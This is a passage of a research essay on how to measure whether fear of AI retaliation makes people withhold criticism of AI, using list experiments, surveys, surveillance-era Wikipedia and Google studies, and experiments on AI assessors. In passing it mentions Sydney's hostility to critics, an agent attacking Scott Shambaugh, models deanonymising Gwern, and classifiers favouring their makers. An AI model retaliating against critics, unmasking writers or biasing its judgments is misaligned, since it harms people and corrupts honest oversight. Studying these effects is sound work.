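and the 95% interval around the 12% runs from about 3% to 21%. If the same 2,000 people had answered a direct question and 12% had said yes, the interval would run from about 10.6% to 13.4%.

Rare fears need even larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people

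Recruiting 12,600 AI researchers would be very hard. A list experiment on this fear would therefore be more practical with the general public, though few members of the public publish criticism of AI.

A list experiment's extra privacy is worth the lost precision only if enough people lie when asked directly. In the example with 2,000 people, the list experiment would be more accurate on average only if lying distorted the direct result by more than about 4.4 percentage points. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined the results of 30 years of list experiments to estimate the size of such distortions. They were often smaller than 10 points and sometimes negligible, according to a summary by PoliSciData. If only 5% of people have the fear, nearly all of them would have to deny it for a list experiment of this size to be more accurate.

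List experiments on political self-censorship support the same conclusion. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used them in early 2015 to test whether Russians were hiding their disapproval of Vladimir Putin from pollsters. They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. Tests with harmless extra statements suggested that longer lists might slightly lower people's counts, so the true gap may have been even smaller.

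### How list experiments fail

Lowered counts are an example of a design effect, in which adding the sensitive statement changes how people respond to the ordinary ones. A statement about vengeful AI might make the list look like a joke, so people stop counting carefully. Researchers can detect some design effects because an extra statement can't reduce anybody's true count. If clearly more people answer "none" in the group with the longer list, something has gone wrong. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates* and *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) both discuss the other main assumption, that people include the sensitive statement in their count if it's true of them. The second paper points out that researchers can't fully check this because they don't know the truthful answers.

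If all five statements are true of someone, they may lie and answer "four", because "five" would reveal that the sensitive statement is true of them. Researchers reduce this risk by choosing ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

Careless answers can distort the estimate as much as lies. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) shows that subtracting one list's average from the other's no longer works when people misreport their counts. Suppose nobody has the fear, but 10% of respondents pick a number at random. Their average answer is 2 with four statements and 2.5 with five. This raises the longer list's average across all respondents by 0.05, so researchers would conclude that 5% of people have the fear.

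People may also disagree about which answer is embarrassing. An engineer at an AI company may not want to admit to fear of AI judgement, while a member of a forum full of jokes about the basilisk may not want to deny it. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) warns that the standard tests for lying can give false alarms in this situation. Researchers often make list experiments more precise by believing everyone who admits the behavior when asked directly and using the list only to estimate how many of the others are hiding it. Jokes undermine this method because it assumes that nobody confesses falsely.

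Finally, the fifth statement in the example combines an action with its motive, as PEN's question did. A list experiment makes it safer to answer honestly, but people who have forgotten what they withheld, or don't know why they withheld it, still can't answer accurately.

### A short questionnaire

A direct questionnaire about particular posts would probably be more useful for studying critics of AI. Wang and colleagues' study of social media users is a good model. They told participants the study was about "patterns of opinion expression" so that people wouldn't guess the hypothesis and adjust their answers. They also asked about specific issues and treated staying silent and softening an opinion as separate outcomes.

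The following questionnaire would go to AI researchers, journalists or forum members under the title "Writing in public".

1. In the past 12 months, about how many posts, articles or comments have you published that criticized a product, company or industry? How many of these were about AI?
2. In the same period, did you write or plan any criticism that you then abandoned, softened, published without your name or shared only in private? How many times did this happen with criticism of AI, and how many times with other criticism?
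3. Think of the most recent time this happened with criticism of AI. What was the criticism about, in general terms, and when did you change your plans?
4. What did you do with it? (Abandoned it; published a milder version; published it without my name; shared it only in private; something else)
5. Why did you do this? (Open answer)
6. Did any of these reasons also play a part? (Tick all that apply: I lost interest; I wasn't sure I was right; my employer might object; someone might sue me; people might attack me online; a government might notice; an AI system might read it and treat me worse; future models might learn bad behavior from it; I didn't want to be unkind; my keyboard might have objected)
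7. Which reason mattered most? Would you have published the original version without it?
8. Please answer questions 3 to 7 again for the most recent time this happened with criticism of something other than AI.
9. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that an AI system will one day treat you worse because of something you have published?

Questions 1 to 4 cover what happened, and motives come up only afterward. This order should produce answers about real decisions. For example, one of PEN's members put aside an idea for a book about civil defense in the Cold War because of how searches for "bomb shelters" and "radiation" might look. A decision like that is easy to remember and describe.

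The open question comes before the list of reasons because a list can suggest a reason that the person never had. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, similarly says that open questions in surveys of AI risk stop people from choosing dangers they had never considered. But open answers take a long time to collect and analyze, and people may leave out reasons that sound foolish, so the list is useful too. Researchers should show the reasons in random order. YouGov took a similar precaution in a poll about human extinction by asking about AI alongside eight other possible causes.

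The keyboard is on the list to measure joking and carelessness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 AI researchers complete the questionnaire and 200 describe criticism of AI that they withheld or altered. Of those 200, six mention AI readers in the open question, 20 tick that reason on the list and five tick the keyboard. Six is a low estimate of how many the fear affected. Subtracting the keyboard's five from the 20 gives a reasonable high estimate of 15, if people joke about both at the same rate. The fear would then have affected between 0.6% and 1.5% of all the researchers, and between 3% and 7.5% of those who withheld or altered criticism.

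Question 8 shows whether these people behave differently when they criticize something else. A researcher who also drops criticism of airlines because an AI might read it probably fears machine readers in general. Question 9 comes last because it reveals what the study is about. It also helps identify people who expect to be punished but publish anyway.

The questionnaire can't count writing that nobody considered. Someone who gradually stops thinking of AI as a subject to write about will have nothing to report in question 2. The questionnaire also needs a good sample. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults about AI in February, and a panel like Pew's would be well suited to studying the public. It would contain too few AI researchers to draw many conclusions about them, so a study of researchers would need a random sample from a list such as the authors at major AI conferences.

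### Answering a survey that an AI might read

People who fear that AI systems will read what they write have good reason to distrust an online survey, because researchers may use a language model to sort the open-ended answers and may later publish the data where crawlers can find it. A frightened person could refuse to take part, deny the fear or write something flattering about AI. A list experiment would protect the answer to one question, but it wouldn't help anyone who is afraid to take part.

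Institutions can disrupt a study about them when it is within their reach, as happened to a survey of Chinese social media users. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie et al., 2022) asked users of Weibo, a network similar to Twitter, about censorship. After two days, the Chinese website hosting the survey stopped it for being politically sensitive. Weibo then suspended two of the researchers who had shared the link. The team moved to another survey platform and got 526 usable responses out of 1,346. Of the Weibo users in this group, 90% said they had censored themselves. However, the most fearful people were probably the least likely to respond, and people angry about censorship had an extra reason to take part.

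Fear of an AI system can distort survey answers even if the system doesn't interfere with the survey. Researchers could measure this distortion by mailing everyone the same paper questionnaire. They would tell a randomly chosen half that a language model will read scans of the forms, and the other half that a person will count the answers by hand and then shred the forms. Both statements would have to be true. Comparing paper forms with a website would be less informative, because people might trust paper more for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a fear of hackers.

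Suppose 8% of the people whose forms a person will count say they held back criticism because of AI readers, but only 5% of the people whose forms a model will read say so. An ordinary online survey would then miss more than a third of the people who would admit it on paper. Researchers would need about 1,060 completed forms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If more people reported the fear to the model than to the human reader, joking or protest would be a more likely explanation than fear.

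Response rates are evidence too. If 30% of one group reply but only 24% of the group with the machine reader do, some people were unwilling to answer at all, and comparing the completed forms will probably understate the distortion. The notice about the language model might also make people worry about something they hadn't thought of. To check whether the reaction is specific to AI criticism, researchers could add an embarrassing question unrelated to AI, such as whether the person has ever faked a sick day. If the notice reduces those admissions just as much, people dislike telling secrets to a machine in general, and the result is little evidence that they fear being punished for criticizing AI.

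## Looking for missing criticism in the public record

If criticism of AI drops just after a frightening event, and mainly among people with reason to be frightened, fear is a plausible cause, though records of what people read and wrote can't establish their motives. Researchers used this approach to study the effects of government surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013. Their results show how much the answer can depend on the method.

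### Wikipedia after Snowden

In a study published in 2016, Penney counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, a total of about 81 million. He chose the article that matched each terrorism keyword on a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The keywords include "dirty bomb" and "car bomb" but also "Nigeria" and "pirates", so he recruited 415 people online to rate how sensitive the topics were. Among other things, he asked how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 to 5, dirty bombs scored 3.45 and Nigeria 2.07. The average was 2.62, so most of the topics worried people only mildly.

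Penney used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a dated event. He fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, a method called segmented regression:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error

Yₜ is the number of views in month t, and "time" counts months from the start of the study. "After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. "Months since" is also 0 before the disclosures, and then counts upward. Penney's results for 47 of the articles, leaving out the one on Hamas, were:

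| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate (views) |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Level at the start of the study | 2,289,153 |
| β₁ | Monthly change before the disclosures | +41,421 |
| β₂ | Sudden change at the disclosures | −693,617 |
| β₃ | Change in the monthly trend afterward | −67,513 |

Adding β₁ and β₃ gives the new trend, a loss of about 26,000 views a month after earlier growth. The counterfactual is the first line extended past June 2013. A year later, the gap between the two lines is about 1.5 million views, more than 40% of the counterfactual. But that figure assumes interest in these topics would have kept growing at the same pace for another year, which nobody can check. The sudden drop is better evidence because it depends much less on this assumption.

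### Where the 20% and 30% figures come from

News reports put the fall at 20% or at nearly 30%. Penney's data support several figures, depending on the articles and the calculation:

| Articles | Calculation | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | Average month before, compared with average month after | 19% |
| All 48 | Sudden drop in the regression | 34% |
| 47, without Hamas | Sudden drop in the regression | 24% |
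| 30 most sensitive | Sudden drop in the regression | 26% |

Comparing averages gives the smallest drop because traffic had been growing. The low-traffic months of early 2012 lower the "before" average, so the comparison understates the drop.

The Hamas article explains most of the difference between 34% and 24%. It usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. The second spike came near the end of the study, so it tilted the trend line for the months after June 2013 upward and lowered its starting point. This made the drop in June 2013 look bigger than it was. Penney reported the results both with and without the article.

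Benton's *Snowden’s disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech* gives the 20% figure, which could be the difference in averages (19.5% in Penney's text) or could come from an earlier draft. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* quotes a version that puts the sudden drop, with Hamas excluded, at 20%, but the published article puts it at just under 25%. Penney's institute, the Citizen Lab, used the phrase "nearly 30 percent" in its announcement, as did Menn (2016) in a Reuters report. Menn also wrote that monthly views fell from 3.0 million to 2.2 million within two months, a 27% drop that is probably the source of the phrase.

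None of these percentages is the effect of surveillance, because other Wikipedia articles lost readers in the same month. Penney therefore ran the same regression on comparison groups that he thought wouldn't worry anybody. Subtracting each group's fall from the 26% fall in the 30 most sensitive articles gives very different answers:

| Comparison group | Its fall | Extra fall in the sensitive articles |
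|---|---|---|
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% | 7 points |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points |
| 26 most popular articles | 7% | 19 points |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% | 24 points |

Penney emphasizes the 11 points. He describes the drop in traffic to the security articles as not statistically significant, but his appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. When he corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last, that drop shrank to about 7% and was no longer significant, while traffic to the sensitive articles still fell by 25%. The result for the security group also depends on which articles it includes. Traffic to the original 25 articles fell by only about 3%. The larger drop appeared after Penney removed the articles on the United Nations and the FBI because they had months with extreme traffic. Some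 of the remaining articles, such as those on espionage and the CIA, could have gained readers because of Snowden or lost them for the same reason as the terrorism articles.

Part of the fall may have other causes. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out that Penney counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could produce a declining trend but not a sudden drop, and it should have affected the comparison articles too. Seasonal changes are a bigger concern, because the months after the disclosures include two summers and the months before include only one. If students read less about these subjects in summer, the regression would attribute some of that seasonal decline to fear. Penney also couldn't tell whether people had found the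 same information elsewhere.

Whether the effect lasted is even less certain. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that Penney still describes a fall in both the short and the long term. But his data end after 14 months, and he cites a study by Sören Preibusch of Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, in which the changes in people's behavior "faded quickly". There is fairly good evidence that some readers avoided these articles in the summer of 2013, but it doesn't establish how many. An AI study that reported only one percentage would have the same weakness.

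### Google searches in eleven countries

Penney adapted his design from *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), in which Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied what people typed into Google. They collected 282 search terms from the Homeland Security list, a list of 101 embarrassing terms suggested by people at a startup incubator, and Google's top 50 searches of 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, a friend and others. Marthews and Tucker then downloaded weekly Google Trends figures for 2013 for the United States and its ten largest trading partners, which gave them 161,876 observations.

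Their regression was:

search index = β × (sensitivity × after) + term effect + country effect + week effect + error

The term effects account for some searches always being more popular than others. The week effects remove anything that changes all searches in the same week, such as a holiday. The coefficient β is a difference-in-differences, which is the change in an exposed group (here, the sensitive terms after the disclosures) minus the change in a comparison group (the other terms) over the same period.

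Searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by 2.07 index points relative to searches for other terms (3.28 points in the United States and 1.95 elsewhere). The overall fall is about 16% of the average index of 13.3, although the paper's introduction puts it at roughly 10%. An earlier version of the paper gave about 5% for the United States, according to a letter from Tucker that Wittes (2014) published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Google Trends reports relative popularity on a scale from 0 to 100, so nobody can convert these figures into a number of missing searches. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, warn of substantial problems with the validity and reliability of Google Trends data in general.

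Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis with a false date in June 2012 and found no fall, which is good evidence against a seasonal explanation. They also considered whether users had switched to a more private search engine. DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, so switching can't explain much.

Another of their checks is of little use because it could not have changed the estimates. They added the number of news stories about Snowden and the National Security Agency to the regression, and the estimates stayed the same to three decimal places. The number of stories was the same for every term in a given country and week, so it couldn't explain why sensitive terms fell relative to the others.

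The biostatistician Thomas Lumley raised a more serious objection to the first version in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), pointing out that searches sensitive for purely personal reasons had fallen too. He wrote that either something else explained the falls or Americans also feared that the agency would find out what pornography they looked for. The 2015 version partly addresses this. When Marthews and Tucker put both government and personal trouble into one regression, American searches that risked trouble with a friend didn't fall. But when they used trouble with family as the only measure of sensitivity, American searches that risked it did fall. The ratings overlap, and it is hard to separate fear of the government from a general wish for privacy.

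The comparison terms are also a problem. A list of the top searches of 2013 will include films, products and people that became popular that year. If more of them became popular in the second half, the comparison group would rise after June for reasons unrelated to surveillance, and the sensitive terms would seem to fall by more than they did. The test on 2012 wouldn't catch this, because the same terms had no reason to become popular that year. This can't explain the whole effect, since the index for the sensitive terms itself fell, but it may have inflated the estimate.

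Both studies measured reading, whereas the fear of AI judgement concerns writing. Someone who skips an article on dirty bombs loses little, and expects that only a spy would know whether they read it. A critic of AI wants readers and may gain a reputation from being read, so writers could be harder to deter than readers. But writers' words also stay online under their names for decades, which could make them easier to deter. We therefore can't use the size of the Wikipedia effect to estimate the size of any effect on criticism of AI, but the design of these studies is useful.

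### Choosing a shock

To adapt it, researchers need a shock, a dated event that suddenly changes how much people expect AI systems to read or judge them. The best shock would be one that writers noticed and that didn't change how much there was to criticize. The available ones all fall short somewhere:

| Shock | What writers might newly expect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney's conversations, February 2023 | Chatbots can resent their critics | Sydney's behavior was itself a reason to criticize Microsoft |
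| Reddit's deal to license posts to Google, February 2024 | Models will train on what they post there | Crawlers had probably copied much of it already, and the deal annoyed users |
| ChatGPT's use of all past chats, April 2025 | Chatbots remember individual people | It concerns private chats, not public posts |
| The attack on Scott Shambaugh, February 2026 | Agents can research and attack a named person | Many writers outside software may not have heard of it |

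The licensing deal is the least frightening of these but allows the cleanest study. It affected one website on a known date, so researchers can compare Reddit with forums that had no such deal, and it didn't reveal any new fault in a model. The Shambaugh case is better for studying people who maintain software. Researchers could measure their fear of retaliation for obstructing an agent by comparing how often, and how bluntly, they rejected code from AI agents before and after February 2026.

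Researchers should also check that the shock frightened anybody. They could ask the same group, before and after, how likely they think it is that an AI system will one day treat them worse for something they published. It is too late to do this for Sydney, but a regularly repeated survey would provide a baseline for the next incident. Without one, if the amount of criticism didn't change, researchers couldn't tell whether people were afraid and wrote anyway or never heard the news.

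### Events that frighten critics also give them material

Snowden's disclosures gave people little new reason to read about dirty bombs, so Penney could treat a drop in readers as a sign of fear. But an AI incident, such as a chatbot threatening its critics, gives people a new reason to write about AI even as it frightens some of them into silence. If the news raises the share of posts that are critical by seven percentage points and fear lowers it by three, an interrupted time series will show only a rise of four points, which could be misread as evidence that nobody held back.

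Difference-in-differences can help if some writers saw the same news but had less to fear from it. Pseudonymous accounts are the obvious candidates, because an AI system would have more trouble connecting their posts to a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers measure the share of posts about AI that are critical in the three months before and after an incident:

| Accounts | Before | After | Change |
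|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 20% | 24% | +4 points |
| Pseudonymous | 20% | 27% | +7 points |

(24 − 20) − (27 − 20) = −3

If the news would have affected both groups equally, the named accounts would also have reached 27%. They fell three points short, so about 11% of the criticism they would otherwise have written is missing, even though their criticism rose during the period.

It takes a lot of data to distinguish an effect this small from zero. With 2,000 posts in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about 3.7 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 10,000 posts per cell, the margin is about 1.6 points. The real margins are wider, because posts by the same person resemble one another and a few prolific writers can dominate a sample.

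The calculation also depends on the two groups changing in parallel when there is nothing to fear. Researchers can test this on earlier news that gave people reason to criticize AI without suggesting that AI would punish them, such as reports of a model inventing legal cases. If pseudonymous accounts always react more strongly to bad news, the missing three points may reflect that tendency rather than fear.

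Pseudonymous accounts can fail as a comparison in other ways:

- **They may be afraid too.** Models have identified Gwern from anonymous comments, and other prolific writers may expect the same. If fear held pseudonymous accounts down by two points, the real loss among named accounts is five.
- **Frightened people may join them.** Suppose nobody goes silent, but some people post their criticism from a pseudonymous account instead of a named one. With the same amount of criticism, both groups might have reached 25.5%, and the move could produce the 24% and 27% in the table. The public would have lost some names but no criticism.
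- **Named writers have more to fear from people.** The incident may remind them that employers can use AI to search old posts. Researchers can compare criticism of another industry, such as airlines. If the gap between named and pseudonymous accounts widens by one point there as well, only two of the three points are specific to AI.
- **Some of the accounts may not be people.** If bots write a growing share of pseudonymous posts, a change in their output would look like a change in human opinion.

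The estimate is too large if frightened people switch accounts, and too small if pseudonymous writers are also afraid. Both errors could occur in the same study, and they wouldn't necessarily cancel out. A second comparison that doesn't depend on pseudonyms would help, such as one between the same writers' posts on pages that crawlers can copy and pages that they can't.

### Building the corpus and checking the classifier

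Searching the web for criticism of AI would find only people who hadn't been silenced. A better method would be to start with a fixed list of writers, such as everyone who posted about AI at least ten times in the year before the shock, and collect everything they publish on any subject. People who stop writing about AI then remain in the data, with a count of zero.

Researchers should report the number of critical posts per writer as well as the share of posts that are critical, because the share can rise even when criticism falls. Suppose a group publishes 100 posts about AI, of which 20 are critical. If fear removes five critical posts and 35 neutral ones, the share rises from 20% to 25%, even though a quarter of the critical posts are gone.

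Hundreds of thousands of posts are too many for people to read, so a language model would have to classify which ones are critical. This is cheap, as Karpathy showed when he graded a month of old forum discussions for $58. To measure the model's error rate, at least two people should label a random sample of posts without knowing the dates, the authors or the model's labels.

Suppose the model catches 80% of critical posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The share it reports will be:

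reported share = 0.80 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

A true share of 20% is still measured as 20%, but 24% is measured as 23% and 27% as 25.25%. The estimated loss therefore shrinks from 3 points to 2.25. If the error rates stay constant, researchers can recover the true loss by dividing the estimate by 0.75, the difference between the two rates.

The error rates may change, because frightened people can disguise their criticism. Someone who used to call an AI system useless might now praise "our wise and generous overlords". If the model catches only 70% of named writers' criticism after the shock, the corrected estimate of the loss rises to about 6 points, twice the true figure. The people labeling the sample therefore need to check its accuracy separately for named and pseudonymous accounts, before and after the shock. They should also mark disguised criticism as a separate category.

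The classifier is an AI system and might treat criticism of its maker differently, since some models favor the companies that made them. Researchers could use models from several companies, replace the names of companies and products with neutral labels, and compare error rates for each target of criticism. They should also use one fixed version of each model for the whole period, so that a model update isn't mistaken for a change in public opinion.

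The finished dataset would rank named people by how much they criticize AI, which is just what a nervous critic fears. Researchers should replace the names with codes before running the classifier and publish only totals, so the study doesn't frighten the people it is about.

### Text that never appears

Even a perfect corpus contains only what people published. Facebook once measured how often people began writing something and didn't publish it. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and recorded when someone typed more than five characters into a post or comment box but published nothing within ten minutes. They didn't record the words. 71% of users abandoned at least one post or comment this way, and they abandoned 33% of the posts they began and 13% of the comments.

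These figures show that people ordinarily discard drafts, so an abandoned criticism of AI is weak evidence of fear. Some of Facebook's users were probably interrupted or decided that their post wasn't good enough. The study also missed anybody who thought of a post but never started typing. A platform could get better evidence by comparing how often people abandon drafts about AI and drafts about other subjects, before and after a shock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate rises from 30% to 36% for AI and from 30% to 32% for everything else. The extra four percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of last-minute withdrawals caused by the shock, though some of them could be due to fear of angry replies rather than fear of AI systems.

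Only the platform could count the drafts about AI risk that people chose not to publish, and it would have to identify each draft's subject to do so. Software on the user's device could sort the drafts and report only totals. Even so, users who learned that a program was scanning their abandoned drafts would have a new reason to keep quiet.

Outsiders can study deletions more easily. They can save a set of public posts and check every month which have disappeared. If deletions of critical posts about AI rise after a shock and deletions of the same writers' other posts don't, fear becomes a more likely explanation. The study has to start before the shock, because a later study's baseline would be missing any posts already deleted. In the earlier example, 20% of named writers' posts were critical before the incident. If they later deleted one in ten of those critical posts, a researcher who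 downloaded the remaining posts would find a starting share of 18.4%. The rise to 24% would then appear to be 5.6 points instead of 4, and the estimated loss would shrink by about half, from 3 points to 1.4.

Criticism that moves to a private venue is harder to follow. Researchers can subscribe to a paid newsletter, but they can't search other people's group chats, and they shouldn't try. They could instead use the public record to identify which writers' criticism fell most, and when. They could then send a questionnaire to those writers, and to some whose public criticism didn't fall, asking what they had abandoned, softened or shared in private.

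### How much criticism there is

Public criticism of AI is plentiful. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a backlash so strong that political strategists write memos about opposition to data centers and investors must consider what public hatred of AI might cost them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay in favor of AI and complained that many of the people developing it fill their public statements with doom.

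Many critics also use their names. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported over 1,000 signatures by November 24. The list of signers was widely reported, and future models will almost certainly train on it or retrieve it. So fear has not silenced critics in general, and a large group of informed people either don't have the fear or don't let it stop them.

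A published list of 1,000 signatories is little help in estimating how many others held back. If fear kept away 5% of the people who would otherwise have signed, about 53 names are missing. If it kept away half, 1,000 are missing, and the list would look the same in either case. The organizers could narrow the range a little if they recorded whom they invited and why people declined.

Signing is also safer than most criticism, because each signer is one of more than 1,000 and somebody else wrote the text. Well-known professors have less to lose than a junior engineer who might later apply for a job through an AI hiring program. The statement is also aimed at a company rather than an AI system, so it doesn't show whether the same people would hesitate to mock Claude. An engineer who deletes a sarcastic post about a chatbot could be as frightened as Yitz was in 2023, but that fear wouldn't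 appear in a count of signatures.

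## Experiments that vary who will read the text

Researchers who rely on traffic and posting records can't be sure what else changed when people became afraid. An experiment can avoid this problem by telling a randomly chosen group that a machine will read their comments and telling everyone else that only people will. The groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute a large difference in what they write to what they were told. The closest existing experiments concern government surveillance, job applications and medical interviews rather than criticism of AI, and their results conflict on whether people are more guarded with a machine or with a person.

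### Surveillance reminders and hypothetical threats

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether a reminder of government monitoring makes people keep political opinions to themselves. She showed a random subset of her 255 American participants a notice that the National Security Agency monitors what people do online. All participants then read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and rated how willing they would be to comment on, like or share it.

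Wayne State's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* presents the study as a test of how surveillance changes the spiral of silence. The effect of surveillance depended on whether people thought most Americans disagreed with them and whether they accepted surveillance as necessary. Those who accepted it were less willing to speak when they felt outnumbered. Because the result depends on three conditions together, it doesn't give a percentage of speech lost, and 255 people is a small sample for estimating a combined effect. If the pattern holds for AI, the people most likely to stay silent are those who feel outnumbered, such as someone who dislikes Claude in a community full of its users.

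*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017), the survey behind Penney's "chilling effects curve", covered more kinds of threat but did not randomize them. All 1,212 American respondents were given every scenario. Of these, 75% expected to be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online in response to a personal legal threat, 62% in response to government surveillance and 39% in response to a vague law against cyberbullying.

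Two of his less-noticed results are closer to the fear of AI judgement. 61% of respondents agreed that they would be more careful about what they said online if an internet company were monitoring them, compared with 78% if the government were. And 76% agreed that they would be more careful if a friend posted about receiving a legal notice, even though nobody had threatened them personally. Reading about Scott Shambaugh could affect other programmers in the same way.

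These percentages are probably much too high. Penney asked directly whether each threat would change people's behavior, which encourages them to say yes, and nobody had to give up anything they wanted to publish. In contrast, 15% thought a legal notice would make them more likely to repost the material it concerned.

### When an AI does the judging

People change how they present themselves when they expect an AI to assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In the most informative study, 1,138 people answered questions about how analytically they approach tasks. Some thought an AI would assess their answers, some thought a person would, and the rest simply described themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.85 among those who expected an AI, 5.60 among those who expected a person, and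 5.42 among those who expected no assessor. Expecting an AI changed answers more than twice as much as expecting a person did, though the difference between those two groups was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. Goergen and colleagues had 1,789 people complete a ranking task that would decide who could join a research pool. They told some participants that an algorithm would make the decision and the others that a person would, and both statements were true. Participants ranked eight attributes, four of them analytical, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to between 10, if they took the top four places, and 26. The median total was 16 when an algorithm would decide and 18 when a person would, so participants tended to rank analytical attributes higher for the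 algorithm.

People seem to do this because they believe AI values analytical thinking. In another experiment, with 2,370 people, the researchers asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This brief exercise reversed the effect, and these participants presented themselves as less analytical than people who faced a human assessor.

For critics of AI, the direction of any effect should likewise depend on what they think an AI will favor. They would soften their criticism if they expected models to resent it, but might just add evidence if they expected models to respect careful argument. Goergen and colleagues also found, in exploratory results, that people facing an AI put less emphasis on ethical and social considerations, which make up much of what critics of AI write about. Among 1,166 Americans who matched the population by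 age, gender and ethnicity, the effect did not vary significantly with AI literacy or attitudes to AI, though it was stronger among younger people.

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) found what looks like the opposite of a chilling effect. They had 157 students think up ideas for a theme park over Zoom, first in groups and then alone. Some students believed a research assistant was monitoring them. Others saw a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was an account the researchers had set up. Three minutes into the group task, the monitor told the students that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. When the researchers later invited feedback on the study, 30.9% of the students with the AI monitor criticized the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of those with the human monitor.

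Politeness probably explains part of that gap, because the students had met the assistant, who delivered the message in person, and it's ruder to complain about someone you have met. In a second experiment, with 117 people, both monitors appeared only as a Zoom feed without video and sent the message in writing. The figures fell to 11.7% (seven people) and zero.

The students also came up with fewer ideas of their own when they thought an AI, rather than a person, was watching. They averaged 6.1 compared with 8.4 in the first experiment, and 6.2 compared with 7.7 in the second. Schlund and Zitek interpret this as resistance, but a chilling effect could produce the same result. The students expressed less where the AI was watching, then complained to human researchers on a feedback form. A critic of AI could similarly write less in public and complain more among friends. Neither experiment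 included unmonitored students, so we can't tell how much either kind of monitoring reduced their output.

### When the machine seems harmless

People can also be more open with a machine. In *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their mental health with an animated interviewer on a screen. In some sessions the interviewer was automatic, and in others a person in another room controlled it. In both cases, the researchers randomly told participants either that it was an AI or that it was "like a puppet", controlled by a colleague who could see and hear them.

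People who believed they were talking to an AI reported less fear of being judged than people who believed a human was in control (16.5 points, compared with 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that detects attempts to make a good impression (56.3, compared with 59.8). Whether a human or an AI was actually in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the colleague in the other room told the researchers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

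The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Gratch and colleagues report a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. They also analyzed only 154 of the 239 people they recruited. Most of the other 85 seem to have failed a check on whether they believed what they had heard about the interviewer. People who doubt a researcher's claims may differ from people who accept them, so excluding the doubters undoes some of the benefit of randomization. The researchers also measured how willing people felt to disclose things, not what they disclosed. USC's announcement of the related journal article, which Gale Lucas led, went further, describing people as more honest about their symptoms.

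Newer studies use language models as interviewers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), some participants felt less social pressure without a human listener, but others gave shallower answers because they had nobody to engage. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as money and crime with an AI caller as with a person, but the sample probably excluded people who disliked the idea and hung up. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that people overshared in chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic. Its 188 participants had different options for editing their transcripts afterward, and those who edited with an AI's help revealed less identifying information.

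People don't always disclose more to machines than to other people. In three laboratory experiments, participants disclosed more to another person than to a robot or a voice assistant. In *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of 1,388 Dutch adults, those who saw more risk in health chatbots were less willing to disclose information to them. This is an association, but it suggests that people's openness with a machine depends on whether they think it is safe.

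### Whether the machine judges, remembers or reports

An AI system can also learn from people without judging them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the five experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 people playing for a few dollars. Players who knew that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, which meant giving up money, apparently to teach the AI fairness.

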